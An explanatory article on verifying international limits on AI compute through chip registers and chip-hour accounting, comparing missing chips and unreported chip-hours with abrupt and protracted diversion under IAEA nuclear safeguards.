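# Stock and Flow Accounting for AI Compute: Missing Chips and Unreported Chip-Hours

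## Chips, chip-hours and the two ways to divert them

Stock and flow accounting for AI compute is a proposed method of checking whether states or companies keep to limits on AI development. Modern AI systems run on specialised chips called accelerators, so an agreement could limit AI by limiting what the parties do with those chips. Checking compliance would require a stock ledger, which lists which chips exist, who holds them and where they are, and a flow ledger, which shows how the parties used the chips' running time over some period. A party could cheat by secretly removing chips from the inventory, or by leaving every chip in place and not reporting some of the hours it uses them. Both are forms of diversion, which means moving declared chips, or their running time, to a use hidden from the verifier, the body that checks compliance.

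No such agreement is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, but he mentioned no agreed limit on computing power (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). US export controls do restrict which chips China can buy, but the United States sets those rules alone and for its own reasons, and they involve no mutual checking.

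The method is therefore found in research papers and draft treaties. One draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. Researchers differ somewhat on how ready the technology is. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years with a serious effort. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, were more guarded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*. They wrote that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that more research and testing are needed to find arrangements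 both countries would accept.

### Why an agreement would count chips

An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 does a narrow range of arithmetic very fast and in parallel, mostly multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP) and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Large AI workloads are either training, which produces a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, or inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. Both normally happen in data centres, where fast cables join many chips into a cluster.

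Training a large AI model takes too many operations for one chip, or even a dozen, to finish in a practical amount of time. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, a single chip would need more than 300 years for the job, and a thousand chips would need about four months. The same arithmetic links the draft treaty's two numerical limits. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s running at 40% would take about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.

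*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, uses this feature to set the scope of verification. It defines AI development or deployment as "large-scale" if it takes thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. Verifiers might choose a much higher threshold, the paper adds, of hundreds of thousands of chips, since the most advanced projects were already near that scale in early 2025. A high threshold keeps inspectors out of universities and away from consumer hardware, but it also leaves small projects unchecked. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced model may be dangerous even without many copies running at once.

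Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI development consumes, as candidates for accounting, on two properties: how narrowly each serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it takes up. Chips do fairly well on both. Algorithms are specialised but take up almost no space. Training data also takes up little space, and it has many smaller-scale uses. Electricity has a large physical footprint, but accounting for it would mean looking into everything else that uses it. Cooling water is worse still because it is not specialised at all. Skilled researchers are fewer, but they do not spend all their time on AI, and other people can acquire their skills.

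A ledger can also balance for chips and chip-hours, but not for datasets or algorithms, because those can be copied. Copying a dataset or an algorithm leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds the original learns nothing about the copies. A chip moved to a hidden site is missing from its old one, and an hour spent on one job is not available for another.

Chips also come from few sources, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the supply chain as open to monitoring. They recommend tracking chips through it rather than searching for secret data centres. They argue that such data centres may be hard to find, and that advances in distributed training (spreading one training run over several sites) will let many modest facilities act as one large one. They would still monitor data centres, but expect tracking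 chips to be more reliable.

A count of operations is still not a good measure of danger, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of FLOP. A model trained at the treaty's limit in a few years will probably be stronger than one trained at that limit today. Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime could indefinitely prevent violations of a fixed size, because chips will become faster and more plentiful and algorithms will improve. They see verification as a way to oversee the most advanced systems while societies prepare defences against what those systems can do.

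### What the parties would declare

Verification in Baker and colleagues' scheme starts with two kinds of declaration. Organisations with large amounts of AI compute would declare what they own, perhaps in a registry of individual chips. They would also declare what they used it for, including the trained models, the training and usage data, the training code, and any technical records the checks require, such as intermediate results and figures on hardware utilisation.

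Declarations of use are much more sensitive than declarations of ownership because they contain an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier examine them only through technology that gives a verdict without revealing the contents. A rival could use the list of data centres in a declaration of ownership to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

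A verifier then has to establish that the declarations are true, that the declared activities obey the rules, and that nothing is missing. For the last of these tasks, Baker and colleagues distinguish two subgoals. Unreported chip-hours are a failure of Subgoal 2.A, under which the verifier checks that nobody is making large undeclared uses of declared clusters. Missing chips are a failure of Subgoal 2.B, under which the verifier checks that there are no large undeclared clusters, whether these stand alone, sit inside a known data centre, or consist of chips scattered over many places.

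Researchers have largely divided the work along this line. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. It uses the same numbered subgoals and places 2.B entirely outside its scope. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) instead examines whether facilities that a state never declares could be hidden on the seabed.

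The rule being verified determines which subgoals a verifier needs. Baker and colleagues point out that if an agreement only caps how much computing power each party may own, the verifier needs only declarations of ownership and Subgoal 2.B, because how the computing power is used doesn't affect compliance. For a ban on training runs above a certain size, the verifier needs both subgoals, because a party could break the ban on either hidden or declared chips.

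### From chips to operations

A stock is a quantity at one moment, such as the number of chips in a country on 1 January. A flow is a quantity over a period, such as the running time those chips supplied during January. The usual unit for the flow is the chip-hour, one accelerator running for one hour, and 24 of them make a chip-day. A simple identity connects stock and flow to the operations that a treaty might limit:

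**operations = chips × hours × peak rate × utilisation**

(With the peak rate in FLOP per second, one multiplies the hours by 3,600.)

The stock ledger gives the number of chips and their model names, which determine the peak rate, the fastest a chip could perform operations if it never had to wait. The flow ledger gives the hours and the utilisation, which is the share of the peak that goes into operations the AI model needs. Utilisation is always below 100%, partly because chips wait for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers also sometimes have a chip recompute a result because fetching the stored one would take longer, and the usual measure, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), doesn't count these repeated operations.

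Utilisation is the hardest of the four terms to verify. A verifier can count chips and measure time with a clock, but no simple measurement reveals utilisation, which Baker and colleagues report ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and the programming. Suppose a party runs its declared work at 40% utilisation and finishes in 95% of the available hours. If it tells the verifier that the work ran at 38%, the same number of operations appears to fill all the hours, which hides the remaining 5%. Compute accounting compares the computing that took place with the computing that verified declarations explain, and much of its difficulty comes from utilisation.

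### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a party has declared 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and running at 40% utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip-day yields 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Over 90 days the fleet supplies 9 million chip-days.

Suppose the party secretly moves 5,000 of the chips to another building and runs them there for 90 days. It gains 5,000 × 90 = 450,000 chip-days, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. That is roughly four times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and fifteen times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The 5,000 chips would pass that limit in under six days.

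If it instead moves no chips but diverts 5% of the fleet's chip-hours for the same 90 days, each chip does 72 minutes of unreported work a day. The total is again 450,000 chip-days (5% of 9 million), or 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

After the removal, an inspector would find 5,000 serial numbers missing from the racks, though the usage records of the other 95,000 chips may be completely accurate. During the skimming, every chip is in its rack with the right serial number, so even a more careful count would find nothing wrong. The only discrepancy is between the hours the chips ran and the hours the declared work needed.

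The two totals are equal on paper, but either could be lower in practice. Hidden chips need a building, power, cooling and fast connections, and a party that scatters them over small sites to avoid notice may achieve less than 40% utilization. Skimmed hours come from machines that already have this infrastructure. But if those hours are spread as 72 minutes a day on each machine, the hidden job has to keep stopping and restarting around declared work that must still look normal.

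What happens afterwards separates the two more sharply. Suppose that on day 90 the verifier shuts the declared data centres or takes control of what runs in them, and that it has not found the 5,000 missing chips. The running totals then look like this:

| Days since the diversion began | 5,000 removed chips | 5% of hours skimmed, access ends on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
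| 180 | 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 365 | 6.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 1,095 (three years) | 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

Removed chips keep producing chip-hours until somebody finds them, they break down, or newer chips make them not worth running. Skimming ends when the party loses access, but the party keeps what it has already made with the skimmed hours. For example, a model trained in those 90 days is a file that the party can copy and run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

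The example pairs a sudden removal with a gradual skim, but the party could also skim suddenly or remove chips gradually. It could run the entire fleet on secret work for four and a half days and collect the same 450,000 chip-days. Or it could take away about 56 chips a day and reach 5,000 on day 90. It would then have only about half as many chip-days, in exchange for a smaller gap at any one inspection. How fast a party diverts is thus a separate choice from what it diverts, and nuclear inspectors, who check that civilian uranium and plutonium do not end up in weapons, have long had to plan for both fast and slow diversion.

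## Abrupt and protracted diversion in nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs checks called safeguards to verify that states that have renounced nuclear weapons do not make them from the uranium and plutonium in their civilian industries. The technical objective of safeguards is the timely detection of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. Inspectors need numerical definitions of "timely" and "significant" to plan their work. An advisory group of outside experts proposed some in 1977, and the IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines (Cochran, 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*).

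### How much and how soon

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which one cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, rehearsed the process and assembled the rest of the bomb. Detection time is how long the agency has to notice the diversion before the state finishes the parts. The agency has used it to set timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

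The table's quantities and conversion times come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), and its timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition, which Cochran quotes. Irradiated material has been inside a reactor, so a state must first separate the plutonium or uranium from highly radioactive waste. Highly enriched uranium is at least 20% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

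| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

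These numbers reflect policy as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, and that the IAEA would need about twice as many inspections if it did the same, which makes any change a budget dispute among its member states. Cochran and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wanted a much larger cut, to about an eighth of the present values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Cochran also objects to the one-month goal, because a prepared state could make the weapon parts in less than a month and diplomats would need longer than that to stop it.

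### Two goals for two speeds

In abrupt diversion, a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in a single action. In protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over one accounting period, usually a year. The IAEA's inspection goal for a facility has a component for each. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion and requires inspectors to visit often enough during the year to conclude that nobody has removed a significant quantity at once. The quantity component covers protracted diversion and requires them to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the whole accounting period, even gradually.

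Heinonen (2017), who once ran the IAEA's safeguards department, reports in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* that 276 facilities had plutonium or highly enriched uranium in 2000. Inspectors fully met the quantity goal at 88% of them and the timeliness goal at 85%. A missed goal was not evidence of diversion, since it could mean only that inspectors had not completed the planned checks. The IAEA gave more weight to the quantity goal when it drew its conclusions. Its annual report for 2015 no longer included figures for meeting either goal.

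In the booklet *IAEA Safeguards*, the IAEA (1983) argued that a state had little to gain from seizing several significant quantities at once. Inspectors would discover the loss at the next inventory, if not before, and the state could instead leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty legally on three months' notice. The IAEA thought it more conceivable, though still unlikely, that a state would take small amounts over several years and keep a secret stockpile for an emergency. A short detection time matters less in that case, because the state needs a long time to collect enough material for one bomb.

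### The material balance

To find a slow loss, inspectors rely on bookkeeping. They divide a plant into areas, and for each area and period the operator draws up a balance:

**opening inventory + additions − removals − closing inventory = material unaccounted for**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,400 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator measures 560 kg, the material unaccounted for is 40 kg, or five significant quantities. The difference could be due to theft or to the accumulated error of thousands of measurements. The result can also be negative, in which case the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

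Plutonium powder sticks to equipment and collects in cracks. Scrap and waste are hard to measure because other substances in them interfere with the instruments. The IAEA publishes the error it expects when an operator closes a material balance, as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. This error is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, 1% for reprocessing (dissolving spent reactor fuel to extract the plutonium) and 25% for stores of waste.

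One per cent of a large plant's throughput is a lot of plutonium. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out the consequence for a plant planned at Rokkasho in Japan, which was to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reproduces the calculation. It uses a formula for the smallest loss that accounting alone can be expected to detect:

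**E = 3.29 × relative error × throughput**

Inspectors must ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard deviations to keep false alarms to 5%, and a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. The two margins add up to the factor of 3.29. With a 1% error and about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium passing through each year, one standard deviation is about 75 kg, so E is 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. On the same assumptions, a loss of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing is missing.

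The figure is for one balance a year without cameras, seals or resident inspectors, so it is not the chance of stealing 246 kg from a real plant. It shows how little inspectors can establish from the yearly balance alone. The standard has not changed even though instruments have improved. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) repeated Miller's result because the expected error for reprocessing was still 1%, and the 2022 glossary lists the same value.

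### How the agency responded

The IAEA first relaxed its goal. According to Lyman, a critic of plutonium reprocessing at the Union of Concerned Scientists, the agency acknowledged that it could not detect the loss of one significant quantity at such plants, and adopted an "accountancy verification goal" based on E, that is, on what the instruments of the time could detect. The term had disappeared from the agency's criteria by 1991, and Lyman suspects that dropping it also hid an embarrassing number. In its booklet, the IAEA defended itself by arguing that it would be unreasonable to set a target nobody could technically reach, and that other measures had to make up for the limits of accounting.

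Cameras and seals are the main such measures. A seal on a tank or a store shows whether anyone has opened it since the last visit. If it is intact, the inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again. Kuperman and colleagues agree that this helps, but note that much of a reprocessing plant is a complex network of pipes, valves and pumps that no camera or seal can cover.

More frequent balances also help against abrupt diversion. If the Rokkasho operator closed the material balance every week, only about 144 kg of plutonium would pass through between balances, and with the same 1% error E would fall to about 4.7 kg, below one significant quantity. However, a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week and requires shutting down and cleaning out the equipment. Weekly balances therefore have to rely on estimates of the plutonium inside running equipment, and each estimate adds its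 own error. The IAEA calls this method near-real-time accountancy.

An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, tested near-real-time accountancy. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors had described the system there as fully operational. A pipe later began to leak, and by 2005 the escaped solution held an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. The loss was steady and nobody was trying to hide it, but the accounting staff first noticed an anomaly eight months after the leak began. They were still ahead of the plant's safety instruments, several of which were faulty.

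The agency also now relies more on assessing a state as a whole. Where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities, it may inspect the declared plants less, reasoning that a diverter would need a secret plant to process the material. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that inspectors can find every secret plant or rule out processing in another country. Historically, secret plants have been the greater weakness. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the older safeguards system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, while the strengthened system has had no known major failure. Small diversions from bulk plants could still have gone undetected, because a yearly balance with a 75 kg error would not reveal them.

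### Counting items and measuring bulk

At most reactors and fuel stores the accounts are much simpler. Fuel arrives in assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods with serial numbers, and nobody opens them on site. The IAEA calls these sites item facilities, to distinguish them from bulk-handling facilities, where the material is a powder, gas or solution. Material unaccounted for at an item facility should be zero, and any other result means a mistake or a theft to investigate. At a typical research reactor, inspectors aim to notice if a single assembly with at most 400 g of highly enriched uranium is missing, which is less than a sixtieth of a significant quantity.

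A count can still be misleading if the items are not what they seem. The glossary lists ways to deceive an inspector, including dummy assemblies and material borrowed from another facility for the day of the visit. Inspectors therefore measure a sample of the items and use seals and cameras between visits. The safeguards system has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place, according to figures Scher and colleagues cite in support of their draft treaty.

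Chips are items in this sense, because each has a serial number and is useless if divided. In its *Summary* (2026) of the report by Scher and Thiergart, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) envisages inspectors visiting data centres to count the chips and examine them for tampering. These inspections would be much like those at a fuel store. States must also send the IAEA an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) identifies an AI counterpart, a confidential hardware inventory report that a company could file covering its chips, servers, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the idea as hard to achieve for now because it requires a central body with the power to demand such reports.

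Chip-hours are more like plutonium in solution, because a verifier cannot put a serial number on an hour of computing. It has to infer how much work the chips did from measurements and an estimate of utilisation, each with its own error. If the verifier could account for the 100,000-chip fleet's 9 million chip-days with the 1% error of a reprocessing plant, the smallest loss it could expect to detect, by the same formula, would be about 296,000 chip-days. That is about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, ten times the limit on training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft.

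A working reactor may be a closer parallel to a data centre than a tank of solution is, because it combines both kinds of accounting. Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies exactly, but new plutonium forms inside them as the reactor runs. The operator calculates the amount of plutonium from records of the heat the reactor has produced. A data centre similarly has a countable number of chips and an output that a verifier must work out from operating records.

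### Where the comparison fails

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips the way states treat enriched uranium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that both have civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce, can be quantified and come from a concentrated supply chain. But nuclear safeguards also depend on properties of uranium and plutonium that chips and chip-hours lack.

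Plutonium lasts, so inspectors can go back and look for it. In 1994, a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai had about 69 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, most of it apparently stuck in the equipment. The operator eventually shut the plant, removed and cleaned out the old equipment, and installed replacements, at a cost of $100 million. By November 1996 it had reduced the unaccounted-for amount to less than 10 kg. Missing chip-hours cannot be recovered or confiscated, because an hour is gone once it has passed. Chip-hours also have no opening or closing inventory, so the balance is simply the hours available, minus the hours explained by verified work, minus idle time. If some hours remain unexplained, the verifier can only check records that it secured at the time.

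Chips last, but they lose value over time. *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a treaty commentary on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts their life cycle at only a few years. Hidden plutonium is as useful to a bomb-maker after ten years as on the first day, whereas a hidden stock of chips becomes outdated as the declared fleets move to newer models. The threat from an undetected theft of chips therefore declines over time, though a few years is long enough to train a model.

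A more basic difficulty is that compute has no significant quantity. Experts disagree about how much plutonium a bomb needs, but a bomb has a known design principle and will not explode below some amount. *Superintelligence Strategy* likens compute's effect on AI capability to fissile material's effect on a weapon's yield. Even if that is right, it shows only that more compute gives more capability, not how much compute is dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls the relationship between training compute and performance unpredictable. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier might prove that a model took fewer than a given number of operations even though no one has shown that this number addresses the risk. Baker also notes that any figure would need revision as algorithms improve.

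A timeliness goal is based on conversion time, which cannot be calculated without an agreed quantity. Negotiators could choose that quantity by political agreement, such as the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft. Conversion time would then depend on how many chips the party uses, whereas for plutonium it depends on the material's chemical form. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, while the entire fleet of 100,000 chips would need about seven hours.

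Radioactivity also makes nuclear inspectors' work easier. Detectors at a border can pick up nuclear material but not chips. Inside an enrichment plant, inspectors can wipe dust from surfaces and analyse the particles, which may show that the operator has enriched uranium further than it declared. Forbidden computations leave no physical residue that distinguishes them from permitted ones, so inspecting a data centre afterwards would be much less informative. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* concludes that verification should monitor computations as they happen, and preferably prevent violations.

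### Two separate distinctions

A state could remove nuclear fuel assemblies all at once or one every few months, and it could empty a tank of plutonium solution in a night or draw off a little each week. Similarly, both missing chips and unreported chip-hours can result from either abrupt or protracted diversion. The table applies this distinction to the 100,000-chip fleet over 90 days.

| | Abrupt | Protracted |
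|---|---|---|
| **Stock: chips** | 5,000 chips leave in one night. The next full count is 5,000 short. | About 56 chips leave each day. The shortfall is small at first and reaches 5,000 on day 90. |
| **Flow: chip-hours** | The whole fleet does secret work for 4.5 days. No chip is missing, but declared work stops or its records are false. | Every chip does 72 minutes of secret work a day. No chip is missing, and declared work continues around the gaps. |

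Three of these cases yield the same 450,000 chip-days by day 90, and the gradual removal of chips about half as many.

Taking a little at a time can conceal the theft of plutonium or chip-hours, because small losses can fall within the measurement error. It gives less protection to someone stealing chips, which can be counted exactly. If 56 chips are stolen on the first day, a complete count of serial numbers on the second day will find 56 missing, and they will still be missing at every later count. To conceal the theft, the thief has to falsify something. One method on the IAEA's list is to overstate legitimate removals, which for chips could mean reporting stolen ones as broken and scrapped.

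For chip-hours, the speed of diversion determines how visible the gap is at any moment. Over the full 90 days, the 4.5-day run and the daily skimming both leave 5% of the fleet's hours without a true explanation. In the week of the run, however, the gap is almost two-thirds of the hours. A verifier with reliable weekly figures would almost certainly notice it, but the secret job would have finished by the end of that week.

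## The case for counting chips

One reason to build the stock ledger first is that inspectors can still find a missing chip later, but not a missing chip-hour. Counting chips also reveals little about what a party does with them, and new chips come from only a few companies.

For some rules, such as the ownership cap that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier only needs to count chips. Such a cap also limits use, because a chip can do only so much computation in a year. At 40% utilisation an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP a year, so 79 of them would fall just short of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A country with an AI industry would hardly accept a cap of 79 chips, but some proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, with training limits as high as 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which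 would correspond to a cap of about 79,000 chips. Two of the proposals also limit computing speed directly, at 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, or roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

The tools for counting chips are also closer to ready than the tools for checking how chips are used. Scher and Thiergart rate a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around most technical methods of checking use until researchers solve several open problems. They note that checking chips' locations is less technically demanding.

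### Why hidden chips may decide the outcome

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, make a more general argument for putting the stock first. They start from the principle that wherever there is enough computing power to break an agreement, somebody must be controlling it. They divide the task into three problems.

| Problem | Solved when | Last resort |
|---|---|---|
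| Preventing escape from the control regime | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Shut the facility down |
| Preventing uncontrolled acquisition | All new chips go to monitored facilities | Halt chip production |
| Detecting hidden capacity | The verifier knows of every facility large enough to break the agreement | None |

If monitoring fails at a declared data centre, someone can still cut the power. If inspectors lose track of new chips, states can close the few factories that make them. But no one can switch off a data centre they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detecting hidden capacity determines whether verification succeeds, because otherwise the verifier monitors only the chips that a party chooses to show. Yet the proposals they compare focus mostly on monitored facilities.

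The case for counting chips gets stronger as algorithms improve and a violation takes fewer chips. Inspectors can still monitor declared chips one by one, but a smaller hidden facility is harder to distinguish from other buildings.

This supports a register only indirectly, however, because a register lists the chips that the verifier already knows about. If every new chip goes to a monitored facility, the verifier has to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, and any it misses will age and break down without being replaced. Koopmanschap and Barten also do not recommend that researchers concentrate on detection, since progress there may be harder.

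The analysis covers only technical feasibility. It leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, as well as how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These omissions matter most for the last resorts. Cutting the power to a data centre is technically easy, but a foreign verifier can do it only if the host state cooperates.

### From the factory to the register

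A verifier can start with the chip supply chain because a few companies control its key steps. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues estimate that only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips.

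This concentration may not last. Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House, goes further, arguing that new algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty shows how a register might work. Inspectors would follow new chips from the fabrication of the processor and memory through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared data centre. Any factory where inspectors could not follow the chips would have to stop making AI chips. For existing chips, each party would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register. It would list the chips' location, type and number, their serial numbers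 where available, and the connections between them.

The party would then update the register at least every 90 days. It would announce any transfer at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval, and inspectors could watch the move. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would stop a party from passing off stolen chips as scrap.

Each entry in the register needs an identifier that ties it to one physical chip. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is stronger than a printed serial number, which a cheat can copy onto a dummy. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the register without learning the key. Someone with physical access to the chip may still be able to extract the key and use it in another device. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for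 Location Verification*, therefore propose to recognise a chip by a fingerprint of its hardware. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small-scale tests.

A chain of custody records how each chip got to its present location. Each company signs for the chips it receives and remains responsible for them until the next company signs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this gives every company in the chain a strong incentive to prevent diversion, because the blame for a missing chip falls on its latest recorded holder. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that registration begin at manufacture, but warns that the system could become symbolic without routine checks.

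Companies have sometimes done such checks in person. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, employees would watch a production run, travel with the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips. US officials have tried a cheaper method on selected shipments. They hid tracking devices among chips they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

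The United States has no full register of the chips it exports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that exporters notify the government of every export, re-export and change of owner for controlled AI chips. These notifications would supply much of the information needed for a register.

Once the chips reach a data centre, inspectors can seal each server they have checked, as they do nuclear stores, and a camera at the exit can show whether equipment has left the building. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles provides a precedent. For thirteen years it allowed inspectors at former missile factories to weigh, and sometimes x-ray, any departing vehicle big enough to hold a missile. Chips fit into much smaller vehicles, so inspectors at a data centre would have to check far more of the traffic. They would also have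 to replace the seal whenever the operator opened a server for repairs.

### Location checks by signal delay

Inspectors can also check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 600 km away. A cheat who delays the reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Using several servers narrows down the area.

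In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Brass and Aarne (2024) concluded that chipmakers could soon add this feature through software alone, at relatively low cost. They found the method much less precise than GPS but harder to fool. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says in the Reuters article *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* that it would show roughly which country a chip is in. That would still help the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, because the bureau has no good way to choose which exported chips to investigate.

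The most systematic comparison of tracking methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). The three researchers assessed whether inspections in person, by mail and by video, inventory software, and ways for a chip to report its own position were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some had further faults.

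The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what the two remaining methods would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any scenario. Feldgoise still said signal-delay checks have serious limitations, and recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases.

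Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (IAPS, 2026) reaches a similar view. It describes on-site inspections as effective but so laborious that officials should save them for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less, but a cheat could stage the scene or generate the footage with AI. Signal-delay checks are relatively cheap and work almost in real time, but they reveal little about chips that are in transit or in a warehouse awaiting installation. Avellar suggests using these checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

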